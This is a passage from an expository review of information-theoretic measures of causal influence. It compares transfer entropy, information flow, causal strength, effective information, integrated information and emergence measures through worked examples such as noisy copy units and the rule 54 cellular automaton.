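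For the noisy copy unit, the second postulate alone determines the values, which are 0.531 and 0.211 bits. In the diamond, cutting the arrow from X to Z would make Z equal to 0 half the time instead of always, so the strength is log₂(1/0.5), or 1 bit. The strength is also 1 bit in the noisy version, at every error rate.

Janzing and colleagues prove that the causal strength of an arrow from X to Y equals the conditional mutual information plus a correction that is never negative and is zero when Y's direct causes are independent. Conditional mutual information therefore understates causal strength only when those causes are dependent. For example, if X is almost a copy of another cause, X adds little to a prediction of Y that already uses that cause, even if Y responds strongly to X.

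Causal strengths aren't additive either. In the diamond, each of the two arrows into Z has a strength of 1 bit, but the two together also have a strength of only 1 bit. With redundancy, the joint strength can instead exceed the sum. Suppose three units copy the same fair bit and a fourth takes the majority value. Cutting any one arrow into the fourth unit makes no difference, so each has zero strength. Cutting two gives 0.415 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. Someone who tested a redundant network like this one connection at a time would wrongly conclude that none of its connections mattered.

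### Two series that copy each other

The objection to transfer entropy is that it can understate influence that passes back and forth. Suppose X and Y are fair bits, and each copies the other's previous value with a small error rate. X copies Y's value and Y copies it back one step later, so Y's own past predicts its next value almost as well as X does. Transfer entropy subtracts everything that Y's past predicts, including what reached Y through X.

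| Copying error | Transfer entropy from X to Y (bits) | Causal strength from X to Y (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.211 | 0.531 |
| 1% | 0.060 | 0.919 |
| 0.1% | 0.009 | 0.989 |

As copying errors become rarer, transfer entropy goes to zero and causal strength goes to 1 bit. Janzing and colleagues include the errors because, with perfect copying, no recording could distinguish this system from two series that each invert their own last value and do not affect each other. Both columns are correct because they measure different things. At an error rate of 0.1%, a forecaster who knows Y's history gains almost nothing by looking at X, but cutting the connection from X would leave Y unrelated to the value it used to copy.

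The simulated time series in the same paper are a continuous version of this example. Each variable is the other's last value, slightly reduced, plus Gaussian noise, scaled so that both variables have a variance of 1. If the noise has standard deviation ε, the causal strength is log₂(1/ε) bits, so it rises by one bit each time ε halves, while the transfer entropy never exceeds half a bit.

The simulations tested whether causal strength can be estimated from a recording. The procedure fits a linear model and treats its prediction errors as the noise. It then shuffles the source's recorded values to make them independent of everything else, feeds them into the fitted model, and compares the result with the original data. Janzing and colleagues ran it on series of 5,000 and 50,000 steps, with noise ranging from 1/2 down to 1/1024. The estimates had large errors when the noise was about 1/64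 or less, where the true value approaches infinity. The procedure also assumes that the causal graph is known and that there are no hidden common drivers.

### Interventional values from recordings

The banana example used the simplest case of the back-door adjustment. In general, an analyst who knows the causal graph looks for a set U of recorded variables that contains no direct or indirect effects of X and blocks every back-door path between X and Y. A back-door path is one that begins with an arrow into X, and it can make X and Y correlated even if X does not affect Y.

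Including a variable in U blocks a path that runs through it, unless two of the path's arrows meet head to head there. A path with such a meeting point is already blocked, and including the meeting point or one of its effects can open it. This is why adjusting for every recorded variable isn't safe. If U meets both conditions,

p(y|do(x)) = Σ p(y|x,u) p(u)

For the woman with migraines, U is potassium. The adjusted probability of a migraine is the same whether or not she eats a banana, so the information flow from bananas to migraines is zero, while their mutual information is 0.19 bits.

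*Information Theoretic Causal Effect Quantification* (Wieczorek and Roth, 2019) restates the whole procedure in information-theoretic terms, using conditional directed information to check for confounding and conditional mutual information to quantify the effect. Some graphs need no adjustment. For example, *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers* (2025) proves that information flow equals conditional mutual information in the graph it uses to explain image classifiers. *CauFinder* (2026), a method for finding factors that could switch cells from one state to another, computes information flow with the back-door formula and trains a neural network to maximise it.

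Ay and Polani give a variant of the diamond in which the adjustment fails because some combinations of values never occur. In one version, Z copies X. In the other, Z copies X when X and Y match and is random when they differ. X and Y never differ in a recording, so the two versions produce identical data, but with Y held fixed, the flow from X to Z is 1 bit in the first version and 0.31 bits in the second. An analyst can determine which version is right only by intervening to make X and Y differ or by knowing Z's mechanism.

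When neither intervention nor adjustment is possible, Lizier and Prokopenko recommend conditional transfer entropy with the shortest history that includes the target's direct causes. They tested this on their cellular automaton, in which each cell responds to one neighbour on either side. The information flow from a cell's left neighbour was 0.523 bits, with the cell's own previous state and its right neighbour held fixed. Conditional transfer entropy was 0.521 bits with a history of one step but 0.193 bits with 16 steps. Without conditioning on the right neighbour, it was 0.080 bits.

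The drop at 16 steps occurs because much of this automaton settles into a repeating background pattern. There, a cell's long history predicts its next state almost perfectly, so its neighbours add almost nothing to the forecast, even though changing a neighbour would still change the cell. Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that analysts should first use information flow to find which cells affect which, then use transfer entropy with a long history to study the moving patterns that carry information across the automaton. Analysts interested in prediction want the history length k to be as long as possible, but k should be as short as the mechanism allows when the aim is to approximate causal effect.

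### What to hold fixed and what to impose

The main objection to interventional measures is that their values depend on the experimenter's choices. One reply is that different choices answer different questions. Holding nothing fixed measures the total effect, and holding the other causes fixed measures the direct effect. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because in the diamond two ways of measuring the direct effect from X to Z give different values. Lizier and Prokopenko say it is enough to hold the target's other direct causes fixed, which gives 1 bit. Ay and Polani say that holding every other variable fixed also measures the direct effect, which gives zero. Causal strength avoids this choice because only the target's direct causes enter its formula.

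The imposed distribution is a separate problem for both information flow and causal strength. Schamberg, Chapman and colleagues (2020), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, ask how the lottery affects people's spending. Winning greatly changes the winner's spending. But the mutual information between winning and spending can't exceed the entropy of winning, which is about 0.00002 bits if one person in a million wins. Information flow and causal strength both equal the mutual information in this case, so by either measure the lottery has almost no effect. That is a reasonable description of spending across the whole population, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know what winning would do.

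Janzing and colleagues considered replacing the natural distribution with the one that maximizes mutual information. This maximum is the channel capacity, which measures potential rather than factual influence. For the noisy copy unit it is 0.531 bits in both versions, because it depends on the mechanism and not on the bias. They preferred factual influence, partly because a sparse record contains too little data on rare inputs to show their effects.

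Schamberg and colleagues instead score each value of the cause separately. For the biased noisy copy unit, the scores are 0.036 bits for X = 1 and 1.786 bits for X = 0, which shows that the rare value has the larger effect. Reporting interventional results this way seems better, because a reader can calculate the average from the separate scores and the frequencies of the values, but can't recover the scores from the average.

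They also argue that neither measure properly separates direct from indirect effects. Their example is a contraceptive pill that may raise the risk of thrombosis directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy, which is itself a risk factor. If the two effects cancelled exactly, taking the pill would not change the risk. But the strength of the arrows taken together could not be zero, because the fifth postulate would then require each arrow to have zero strength. Information flow does give zero for the total effect. However, it can measure the direct effect only by fixing whether the woman is pregnant, and it cannot isolate the indirect effect.

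Ay (2020) raises a more basic doubt about the measure in *Confounding Ghost Channels and Causality*. An intervention perturbs the system, so it is unclear how far the result describes the undisturbed system. In the diamond, for example, Z is always 0 until someone sets X independently of Y, and then Z is 1 half the time. Information flow also lacks a chain rule, so the flows from several sources don't add up to a total.

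Ay's alternative uses ordinary conditioning but ignores differences between source values that don't change how the target's mechanism responds. Suppose Z copies Y, and X is almost always equal to Y. If X comes first in the standard calculation, it appears to supply nearly all of Z's 1 bit. Z's mechanism responds the same way to every value of X, so Ay's method groups those values together and assigns zero to X and the full bit to Y. The contributions always sum to the total mutual information. The method requires no intervention, but the analyst must know how the mechanism responds to every combination of inputs, including those that never occur. Ay has worked out the method only for networks with several inputs and one output.

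Runge (2016), in *Quantifying information transfer and mediation along causal pathways in complex systems*, considers the strength of an influence much harder to define universally than its existence, and notes that different research questions call for different properties. Janzing and colleagues likewise say that a measure can violate their postulates and still be appropriate for some purposes. The postulates also don't determine a single measure. Ay reports that the newer measure satisfies them too, but in the diamond it gives zero for both arrows into Z, because its contributions must sum to a mutual information of zero, while causal strength gives 1 bit for each.

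## Influence as a property of the transition matrix: effective and integrated information

Y copies X equally well in both versions of the noisy copy unit, yet transfer entropy, information flow and causal strength all fall from 0.531 to 0.211 bits when X becomes biased. Comolatti and Hoel (2022), in *Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation*, regard this kind of dependence as a serious problem. They argue that if influence depends on how often each state occurs, then a light switch's power over its bulb depends on how often someone flips it. The alternative view is that influence belongs to the mechanism, so an analyst should compute it from the transition matrix alone and give every present state the same weight.

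### Effective information

Effective information does this by setting a system to each of its n states equally often and taking the mutual information between the imposed states and the ones that follow. *When the map is better than the territory* (2016) traces it to work by the neuroscientists Giulio Tononi and Olaf Sporns in the early 2000s, who used it to measure the influence of one part of a system on another. Anyone who already has the transition matrix can skip the experiment and use a formula that Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, write out before splitting the total among sources:

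EI = (1/n) Σ p(j|i) log₂ [p(j|i) / p̄(j)], summed over all present states i and next states j

Here p(j|i) is the entry in row i and column j, and p̄(j) is the average of column j. Each row contributes according to how much it differs from the average row. If all the rows are the same, the present state makes no difference to the next one and effective information is zero. Effective information reaches its maximum of log₂ n bits when every state leads with certainty to a next state that no other state leads to.

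For the noisy copy unit, with all four present states equally likely:

| Quantity (bits) | Fair source | Biased source |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the next state | 2.000 | 1.469 |
| The same, given the present state | 1.469 | 0.938 |
| Effective information | 0.531 | 0.531 |

The bias still makes X's next value easier to guess, but it lowers both uncertainties by the same amount, so their difference doesn't change. Effective information would be 0.531 bits even if X were always 1 during normal operation.

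In this case, because Y treats 0 and 1 symmetrically, effective information equals the channel capacity that Janzing and colleagues considered and rejected. The two differ for a unit that turns on only when both of its inputs are on. Setting the inputs uniformly at random turns the unit on a quarter of the time, which gives an effective information of 0.811 bits. Choosing the inputs so that it turns on half the time would give 1 bit, which is the channel capacity.

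Comolatti and Hoel (2025), in *Consilience in Causation*, the journal version of their earlier paper, break effective information into two terms. Determinism is high when each state has a predictable successor, and degeneracy is high when many states lead to the same successors:

determinism = 1 − H(next | present) / log₂ n

degeneracy = 1 − H(next) / log₂ n

EI = log₂ n × (determinism − degeneracy)

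In the noisy copy unit, the bias raises determinism from 0.27 to 0.53 because X becomes more predictable. It also raises degeneracy from 0 to 0.27 because every state now tends to lead to X = 1. Effective information is determinism minus degeneracy, so it stays about the same.

### What a cut destroys

Effective information doesn't distinguish a connected system from a collection of separate parts. Two units that copy with a 10% error rate have 1.062 bits of effective information whether each copies its own last value or the other's. Integrated information theory, which Tononi proposed as a theory of consciousness, separates these cases by cutting the system into parts and measuring how much of the system's influence on itself the cut destroys.

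Take the two units that copy each other, and set X to 1 and Y to 0. X will probably become 0 and Y will probably become 1. Cutting the connection from X to Y means feeding Y random bits in place of X's value, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The probabilities of the next state are then:

| Next (X,Y) | Intact | X to Y cut | Both connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| 0,1 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
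| 1,0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 1,1 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.25 |

The relative entropy between the intact column and each of the others measures how much each cut changes the distribution. It is 0.531 bits for cutting the connection from X to Y and 1.062 bits for cutting both connections, and the values are the same for the other three present states. Cutting only the connection from Y to X also gives a relative entropy of 0.531 bits.

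The theory uses the cut that changes the system least, on the reasoning that a system is only as unified as its weakest connection. For this pair, the result is 0.531 bits. For the two units that copy themselves it is zero, because neither affects the other. It is also zero for the noisy copy unit, because Y has no effect on X, so a cut in that direction changes nothing. Albantakis (2021), in *Quantifying the Autonomy of Structurally Diverse Automata*, explains that every feed-forward system scores zero by construction, since the theory requires each part to have both causes and effects in the rest of the system.

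The cut resembles the one in causal strength, but with uniform weights. Cutting X from Y in the biased noisy copy unit therefore gives 0.531 bits instead of 0.211.

This example of a cut simplifies the full calculation, which applies to one state of the system at a time. The full calculation measures how well each group of units constrains the system's previous and next states, and it searches over cuts and subsets of units to find the most integrated part. Some researchers compute related quantities from trajectories, but the theory's own measures require perturbing the system or knowing its transition matrix.

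### Observed and causal autonomy in evolved automata

Albantakis, one of the theory's developers, tested how much the choice between recorded and imposed states matters in practice. The test systems were simulated agents, each controlled by a small network of binary logic gates with up to four hidden units between sensors and motors. The wiring and the gates evolved. Each agent had to follow a path on which symbols marked the left and right turns.

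The task had three versions. In the first, the two symbols always had the same meaning. In the second, their meanings changed at random from trial to trial, so the agent had to work out which was which and remember it. The third had four symbols with random meanings. Albantakis ran 50 independent evolutions of each version and took one agent from the end of every run. All 50 agents completed every path in the first version, 31 did in the second, and 16 did in the third. In each version, some successful agents had recurrent connections between hidden units and others did not.

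Albantakis then computed a measure of autonomy proposed by Nils Bertschinger and colleagues. It is the information that an agent's present state gives about its next state beyond what its recent surroundings give. The last four sensor readings represented the surroundings. Computed from recordings of the agents performing the tasks, autonomy was close to zero when the symbols had fixed meanings and about 1 bit in the other two tasks, and it varied very little among agents doing the same task. That bit is probably the agent's memory of which symbol means which turn.

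The causal version of the measure, which weights all states equally, was also higher in the tasks with changing symbols, but it varied a good deal among agents doing the same task. The correlation between the two versions was 0.70. Effective information had a correlation of 0.78 with its observational counterpart, the mutual information between successive recorded states. Albantakis also measured how hard the networks' activity was to compress. The ranking of the three tasks based on recordings made during the task was the reverse of the ranking based on runs that began in every possible state.

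The two versions of autonomy had a correlation of 0.70 across all 97 agents, but this overstates how closely they agree. The observed version hardly varied within a task, so most of the correlation must come from differences between tasks. Among agents solving the same task, the recordings predicted the causal measure poorly.

Albantakis concludes that autonomy depends on how a system produces its behaviour, so two agents that behave identically can differ in autonomy. On this view, there is little reason to prefer measures based on recordings when the wiring is known. But the causal values also reflect how the networks respond to states they never entered during the task. Evolution could not select for those responses directly, and some of the variation in these values between agents may come from incidental wiring that never affected their behaviour.

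### Should unvisited states count?

Comolatti and Hoel's main argument for counting states the system never visits is that observed frequencies can hide obvious causes. If every gate in a ring copies its neighbour and all the gates are on, nothing ever changes. The mutual information between successive states is then zero, as it is in any system that has settled into a fixed state, even though each gate completely determines the next. If all possible states are weighted equally, the mutual information is 1 bit per gate.

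They also argue that setting states uniformly works like a randomised experiment, because it removes the effect of common drivers. Jansma and Hoel make the same comparison. This is a good argument for intervening, but not specifically for giving the states equal weights. Setting X with a biased coin that lands on 1 nine times in ten would remove the effect of common drivers just as well, and would give 0.211 bits for the noisy copy unit.

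Weighting all states equally can also hide differences in how networks normally run. Suppose unit Z is always 0 when a network runs normally. In design A, Y copies X when Z is 0 and takes random values when Z is 1. In design B, Y copies X when Z is 1 and takes random values when Z is 0. In normal running, X therefore determines Y completely in design A and never affects it in design B. But if an analyst sets Z to 0 and 1 equally often, Y matches X three-quarters of the time in both designs, and the effective information from X to Y is 0.19 bits in both. This measure therefore can't show whether the working network relies on the connection from X to Y.

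Comolatti and Hoel give an example in which uniform weights lead to an absurd result. You go away and ask a friend to water your plant, the friend forgets, and the plant dies. It would have lived if either the friend or the Queen of England had watered it, so if both interventions count equally, the Queen is as much to blame as the friend. Comolatti and Hoel reply that the problem doesn't arise once a model contains only sensible possibilities, such as the states of a set of connected gates or neurons. But it remains in designs A and B, which contain only such possibilities.

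They prefer to compromise by giving equal weight only to states close to the actual one. If three units are in state 001 and the analyst allows at most one unit to flip, the states that count are 001, 101, 011 and 000. They acknowledge that this leaves open how close a state must be to count. For continuous systems, *Causal Geometry* (2020) averages over the interventions that an experimenter can perform or model. Both proposals seem more sensible than counting every state, but under either one, the transition matrix alone no longer determines the strength of an influence.

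### Causal Emergence 2.0

Much of the argument about uniform weights concerns causal emergence, the claim that a coarse description of a system can contain stronger causes than a detailed one. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi proposed it in 2013 after finding that merging a system's states could raise its effective information. Frederick Eberhardt and Lin Lin Lee criticised the reliance on a uniform distribution, as did Scott Aaronson. According to Comolatti and Hoel, the objection is that causal emergence depends entirely on that distribution. If states are weighted by their observed frequencies instead, effective information is ordinary mutual information, which merging states can never raise.

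A variant of the noisy copy unit shows how the weights can create a gain. X has four settings. One makes Y equal to 0 with probability 0.9, and the other three make Y equal to 1 with probability 0.9. When the four settings are equally likely, the effective information from X to Y is 0.412 bits. Merging the three equivalent settings into one gives the two remaining settings a weight of one half each and raises effective information to 0.531 bits. The mechanism hasn't changed, but the setting that usually makes Y equal to 0 now has twice its former weight.

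Hoel (2025), in *Causal Emergence 2.0*, accepts that a theory of emergence shouldn't depend on the assumptions behind effective information. Integrated information theory justifies a uniform distribution on the grounds that it describes the system from the system's own perspective, but Hoel notes that this persuades only people who accept the theory's postulates about consciousness. Hoel still recommends applying uniform weights separately at each level of description. Otherwise, the strength of the link between a light switch and a bulb would depend on how many atoms make up each position of the switch.

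The new theory, however, doesn't require uniform weights. It replaces effective information with more basic quantities, such as determinism minus degeneracy without the factor of log₂ n. Hoel reports that coarse descriptions can still score higher when the weights at both levels come from observed frequencies, and cites the tests by Comolatti and Hoel as evidence that this holds generally.

Those tests covered more than a dozen measures of causation from philosophy, psychology, statistics and other fields. The main test system had 16 states in two groups of eight and always jumped from one group to the other. Comolatti and Hoel varied how predictable the jumps between individual states were, and weighted the states by observed frequency, uniformly, or by closeness to the actual state. Under all three weightings, the two-group description often had stronger causes than the 16-state description.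 The exception was effective information with observed frequencies, which showed no gain on average, as the critics had said.

The system was built so that the two-group description was perfectly predictable however noisy the individual states were, which makes the result less surprising. But Comolatti and Hoel also found gains in networks of noisy logic gates, where the coarse description was not perfectly predictable.

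The new score, determinism minus degeneracy, can also rise when effective information does not, because it is effective information divided by log₂ n, where n is the number of states. For example, suppose two binary units that match now will match at the next step, and two that differ will still differ, but their individual values are otherwise random. The present state gives 1 bit about the next, whether the description lists all four states or only "match" and "differ". Effective information is therefore the same for both descriptions, as in a similar eight-state example of Hoel's, but the new score rises from 0.5 to 1 because n falls from four to two.

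When this version of the score uses observed frequencies, merging states can't increase the mutual information, so any gain must come from the smaller divisor, log₂ n. Dividing by log₂ n is a reasonable way to compare descriptions of different sizes, but it means that the robustness Hoel cites concerns which description scores higher, not how strong a given influence is.

### Emergence measured from recordings

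Fernando Rosas, Pedro Mediano and colleagues developed another theory of causal emergence that needs no interventions. It starts from a large-scale feature V of the system, such as the average position of a flock of birds, and asks whether V predicts its own future better than the parts do:

Ψ = I(V now; V later) − Σ I(part now; V later), summed over the parts

A positive Ψ is enough to establish emergence as this theory defines it. For the two units that keep matching or keep differing, let V be whether they match. Over many recordings from random starting states, V gives 1 bit of information about its own future, all of it synergistic because neither unit alone gives any, so Ψ is 1 bit.

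A negative Ψ is harder to interpret, because the sum counts information shared by several parts once for each of them. Suppose three units always have the same value V, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and stays fixed throughout a recording. V gives 1 bit about its future value, and so does each unit, so Ψ is 1 − 3 = −2 bits. The more parts a system has, the more easily this double-counting hides real synergy. *Improved estimators of causal emergence for large systems* (Sas, Rosas and colleagues, 2026) adds the shared information back in stages. The first stage adds the information common to all the parts, multiplied by one less than the number of parts. In the example this adds 2 bits and brings the total to zero, which is correct because the units only duplicate each other. Later stages correct for information shared by smaller groups, but require more computation.

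Sas and colleagues tested the corrected measures on a simulated flock of ten birds that steer towards the group, align with their neighbours and avoid collisions, and on data from real flocking. They report that the measures detected emergence in both. The corrections require a definition of shared information. Researchers disagree on that definition, but Sas and colleagues say the available ones tend to give similar results in practice.

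Hoel objects that mutual information can't measure causation because it depends on how varied the data are. For example, in any single recording, the two matching units either match throughout or differ throughout, so V never changes and Ψ is zero, while effective information is always 1 bit. Sas and colleagues likewise say that information measures capture statistical dependence, not causal mechanisms. Liu and Zhang (2026) point out in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* that such criteria are different quantities and can rank the same system differently. For the matching units, the change in effective information is zero, the Causal Emergence 2.0 score doubles, and Ψ is 1 with data from many recordings but 0 with data from one.

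## Why one recording can fit several mechanisms

In the last example, adding recordings changed the result because recordings with different starting states cover more of what the two units can do. But some systems never visit the states in which two possible mechanisms would behave differently. Even an endless, error-free recording of such a system fits both mechanisms.

### The copying pair and the inverting pair

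Ay and Polani give an example with two bits, X and Y, which are equally likely to start as 0,1 or 1,0. In the copying pair, each bit takes the other's last value. In the inverting pair, each bit takes the opposite of its own last value and ignores the other bit. Either way, the pair alternates between 0,1 and 1,0 forever.

| Present (X,Y) | Next state of the copying pair | Next state of the inverting pair |
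|---|---|---|
| 0,1 | 1,0 | 1,0 |
| 1,0 | 0,1 | 0,1 |
| 0,0 | 0,0 | 1,1 |
| 1,1 | 1,1 | 0,0 |

The mechanisms differ only after 0,0 and 1,1, which never occur in the recording.

Transfer entropy from Y to X is zero in both pairs, because X's present value determines its next one. Information flow measures how much X's next value depends on Y when X's present value is held fixed and Y is set to 0 and 1 equally often. In the copying pair, X's next value always equals the value given to Y, so the flow is 1 bit. In the inverting pair, changing Y does not affect X's next value, so the flow is zero.

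| Measure (bits) | Copying pair | Inverting pair |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy from Y to X | 0 | 0 |
| Information flow from Y to X | 1 | 0 |
| Causal strength of the arrow from Y to X | 1 | 0 |
| Effective information of the whole pair | 2 | 2 |
| Change made by the least damaging cut | 1 | 0 |

As in the earlier comparison of connected and separate units, effective information can't distinguish the pairs, although the cut can.

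The flow of 1 bit depends on fixing only X's present value. Ay and Polani's formula, however, fixes X's whole past. Taken literally, it gives zero for the copying pair after the first step, because Y's present value is a copy of X's previous value and is therefore fixed too.

Sixteen deterministic mechanisms fit the same recording, because each of the two unvisited states could lead to any of four next states. In nine of them the units influence each other, in six only one unit influences the other, and only in the inverting pair is there no influence. These counts don't give the probability of each case.

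Preferring simple mechanisms doesn't help us choose between the pairs, since every unit in either pair responds to exactly one unit. Assuming faithfulness, as many methods do to infer causal graphs from data, doesn't help either. *Towards a Framework for Observational Causality From Time Series* (Sigtermans, 2019) defines faithfulness as the assumption that the independences in the data are exactly those that follow from the graph. Once we know X, knowing Y doesn't help predict X's next value, and once we know Y, knowing X doesn't help predict it. Each pair's graph implies only one of these independences, so both graphs violate faithfulness.

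### One recording, any flow from 0 to 1 bit

In Ay and Polani's variant of the diamond, a recording also can't show how strongly X influences Z. X and Y always match unless someone intervenes, so the recording looks the same whether Z always copies X or copies X only when X and Y match and otherwise takes a random value.

To get the flow from X to Z, hold Y at 0 and set X to 0 and 1 equally often. The full copier always matches X, so the flow is 1 bit. The partial copier is 0 whenever X is 0, and is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when X is 1, so it is 0 three-quarters of the time. The contributions to its flow are:

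X set to 0: log₂(1/0.75) = 0.415 bits

X set to 1: 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.75) + 0.5 log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.208 bits

The average is 0.31 bits, and holding Y at 1 gives the same result.

The two versions also differ in whether Y affects Z. Y has no effect in the full copier, but in the partial copier X and Y affect Z in the same way, so the flow from Y to Z with X held fixed is also 0.31 bits.

Suppose that when X and Y differ, Z takes X's value with probability q and Y's value otherwise. The full copier has q = 1 and the partial copier has q = 0.5. If q = 0, Z copies Y and the flow from X is zero. Every value of q produces the same recording, so the recording is compatible with any flow between 0 and 1 bit.

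Conditional mutual information is misleading when Z always matches both X and Y. It is zero between X and Z given Y, and between Y and Z given X. An analyst who tested the arrows from X to Z and from Y to Z separately, and deleted any with a value of zero, would delete both despite this match.

### Rule 54

Lizier and Prokopenko studied a much larger example, a cellular automaton of 10,000 cells that they ran for 600 steps under rule 54. Under this rule, a cell flips if at least one of its two neighbours is 1 and otherwise keeps its value. With 16 steps of history, the transfer entropy from a cell's left neighbour was only 0.080 bits, or 0.193 bits when conditioned on the right neighbour, while the information flow was 0.523 bits.

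Most of the gap between 0.193 and 0.523 comes from the repeating background pattern, which cycles through four rows:

0001 0001 …

1011 1011 …

0100 0100 …

1110 1110 …

Down each column, a cell either alternates between 0 and 1 or repeats 0, 0, 1, 1. Its last three values determine the next one. With 16 steps of history, its neighbours add no information about that next value, so transfer entropy is zero in the background.

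Changing a neighbour can still change the cell. The left neighbour alone determines whether the cell flips when the right neighbour is 0, but the cell flips regardless when the right neighbour is 1. Each neighbour is 0 half the time in the background, so the flow from the left neighbour is 0.5 bits, close to the 0.523 bits for the automaton as a whole.

The background depends on the neighbours' influence on each cell. A binary cell that responded only to its own last value could stay constant or alternate, but it could not repeat 0, 0, 1, 1. Lizier and Prokopenko describe the neighbours as part of the cell's memory because information about its state passes into them and returns a few steps later.

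They also calculated both measures for individual cells and steps. When a moving pattern reaches a cell, the cell breaks out of its usual cycle, so its history predicts its next state poorly. Conditional transfer entropy then reached as much as 9.22 bits. At that peak, the cell's history and right neighbour alone gave its actual next state a probability of about 1 in 600, and adding the left neighbour made it certain. Information flow never exceeded 1.07 bits and was about as high in the background as in the moving patterns, since the same rule operates in both.

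Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that both results are correct, because one is about predicting a cell and the other about the effect of changing its neighbour. They think transfer entropy is closer to what people usually mean by information transfer, because it picks out the moving patterns that researchers had long regarded as the automaton's signals.

This convincingly explains what the measures mean, but they are not equally easy to obtain. Cells that remembered their own last three values and ignored their neighbours could produce the same background. Someone who recorded only the background would need to know the rule, or at least that cells respond only to the previous step, to conclude that the neighbours matter. The moving patterns provide evidence that the background lacks, because they make cells depart from their own cycles.

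### When the measures agree that a link exists

Transfer entropy can also indicate a link where there is none. In the cellular automaton rule 54, Lizier and Prokopenko found positive transfer entropy from cells two places to the left, with local values of up to 6 bits, although influence cannot travel that far in one step. Those cells were correlated with the true neighbours, and conditioning on them removed the false link.

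Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation*, write transfer entropy, conditional transfer entropy and information flow as the same kind of conditional mutual information. The difference is whether the probabilities come from observing the system or intervening in it. The measures therefore agree about a direct link when these probabilities match, which they do under three conditions:

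- The recording includes all the target's direct causes, with no unrecorded driver of both source and target.
- The analyst conditions on all the target's other direct causes, including any relevant part of its own past, and on none of its effects.
- Every combination of values of the source and those other causes occurs.

Under these conditions, the target's next state has the same probability whether its causes are observed at certain values or set to them. Conditional transfer entropy, information flow and causal strength are all positive if changing the source changes that probability in at least one case, and all zero otherwise.

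The condition about other causes applies to interventions too. In the original diamond, the information flow from X to Z was zero until Y was held fixed. The effective information from one input of an exclusive-or unit is also zero if the other input varies uniformly, even though the first input affects the output.

*Towards a robust approach to infer causality in molecular systems* (2025) calls one-way information transfer a necessary but not sufficient condition for a causal link. In one of its simulations, an unrecorded common driver misled transfer entropy, which shows that the condition is not sufficient. The condition may be necessary in noisy molecular systems, but it is not necessary in general. If Y inverts itself at each step and X copies Y, influence between them runs only from Y to X, but without noise X's past predicts X perfectly, so the transfer entropy from Y to X is zero.

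### Why the sizes can still differ

Conditional transfer entropy and information flow can both show that a link exists but give different values for its size. For the two values to be equal, Lizier and Prokopenko require that the history contain only the target's past states that directly affect its next state, that every combination of states occur, and that the source have the same probabilities whether the other causes are observed or set.

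Rule 54 nearly meets the requirement about the source's probabilities. A cell's left neighbour shares only 0.01 bits with the cell and its right neighbour, so conditional transfer entropy with one step of history comes close to the flow. The shared information is 0.03 bits under rule 110 and 0.13 bits under rule 18, so the approximation is probably worse for those automata.

For linear systems, *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* gives an exact formula for the gap. It defines a response measure as the square of the source's coefficient, times the source's variance, divided by the variance of the target's noise. It expresses Granger causality as the proportional increase in error variance when a model leaves out the source. With one source, one target and one step of history,

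Granger causality = response × (1 − ρ²)

where ρ is the correlation between the present values of source and target. When the source is left out, the target's own value partly replaces it in the forecast, and Granger causality credits the source only with what is left. In the earlier example where successive values of X had a correlation of 0.9, ρ² is 0.405. The response is 1, so Granger causality is 0.595, which corresponds to the transfer entropy of 0.34 bits. At ρ = 0, Granger causality equals the response. As ρ approaches 1 or −1, it falls to zero, and at the limit a regression can no longer separate the source from the target.

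Conditioning on further variables can only widen the gap. The same paper applied the formula to brain scans of ten people at rest, divided into 80 regions and eight networks. On average, Granger causality between networks was 39.4% below the response when the calculation conditioned only on the receiving network, and 73.0% below when it conditioned on all the others as well. The response was calculated from a linear model fitted to the same scans, without stimulating the brains, so it describes a real causal effect only if the model includes all the relevant causes.

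The gap depends on how correlated the measured signals are, not on how nonlinear the system is. In simulations of sound waves, it was about 47% for weak waves, 1% for waves about to form a shock, and 54% for fully developed shock waves. Near shock formation, slight shifts in the steep wavefront stopped the readings of neighbouring probes from varying together. The units of strongly coupled networks do tend to vary together, so the gap is likely to be large there.

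Measures of causal influence can differ in size because they quantify different effects, so a difference does not mean that one measure has failed. In *Information transfers and flows in Markov chains as dynamical causal effects*, Smirnov derives 11 related measures, including transfer entropy and information flow, by starting with the simplest causal effects and adding complexity one step at a time.

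### How noise helps

Noise can bring a system into states it would otherwise never visit. Suppose each unit in the copying and inverting pairs makes an independent error on 1% of steps. Starting from opposite values, a pair takes about 50 steps on average to reach 0,0 or 1,1. From 0,0, the copying pair then stays at 0,0 with probability 0.98, while the inverting pair moves to 1,1 with probability 0.98. Observing one such step is therefore strong evidence about which mechanism produced the recording.

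With noise, transfer entropy also distinguishes the pairs, staying at zero for the inverting pair and becoming positive for the copying pair. It now agrees with causal strength about whether a link exists, but its value for the copying pair is still smaller. If errors occur on only 0.1% of steps, however, the first informative state takes about 500 steps to appear, so transfer entropy is hard to distinguish from zero in a short recording.

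Sigtermans compares noise to "soft" interventions, which influence a variable without fixing its value. The comparison works only if the noise affects each unit independently. If every error flipped both units together, they would always have opposite values, so the states 0,0 and 1,1 would still never occur.

Measurement errors also make the mechanism harder to identify, because they change the recording without changing the system, and they can hide an influence. In the sound-wave simulations, the standard estimate of the response fell from 124 to 3.9 when sensor noise reached 30% of the signal. Subtracting the known noise from the calculation removed most of this bias when the noise was moderate.

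A link can be easiest to detect from a recording when the system is moderately noisy, even though the influence would be stronger without noise. Ay analyses a source that inverts its own last value and a target that takes the opposite of the source's last value, both with errors. Transfer entropy is zero without errors, because the target's past fully predicts its next value, and zero again when every value is random, because that much noise destroys the influence. With one step of history, it peaks at about 0.33 bits when errors occur on roughly 10% of steps. Ay's own measure is 0.53 bits at that error rate and rises to 1 bit as the errors disappear.

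### Settling a particular case

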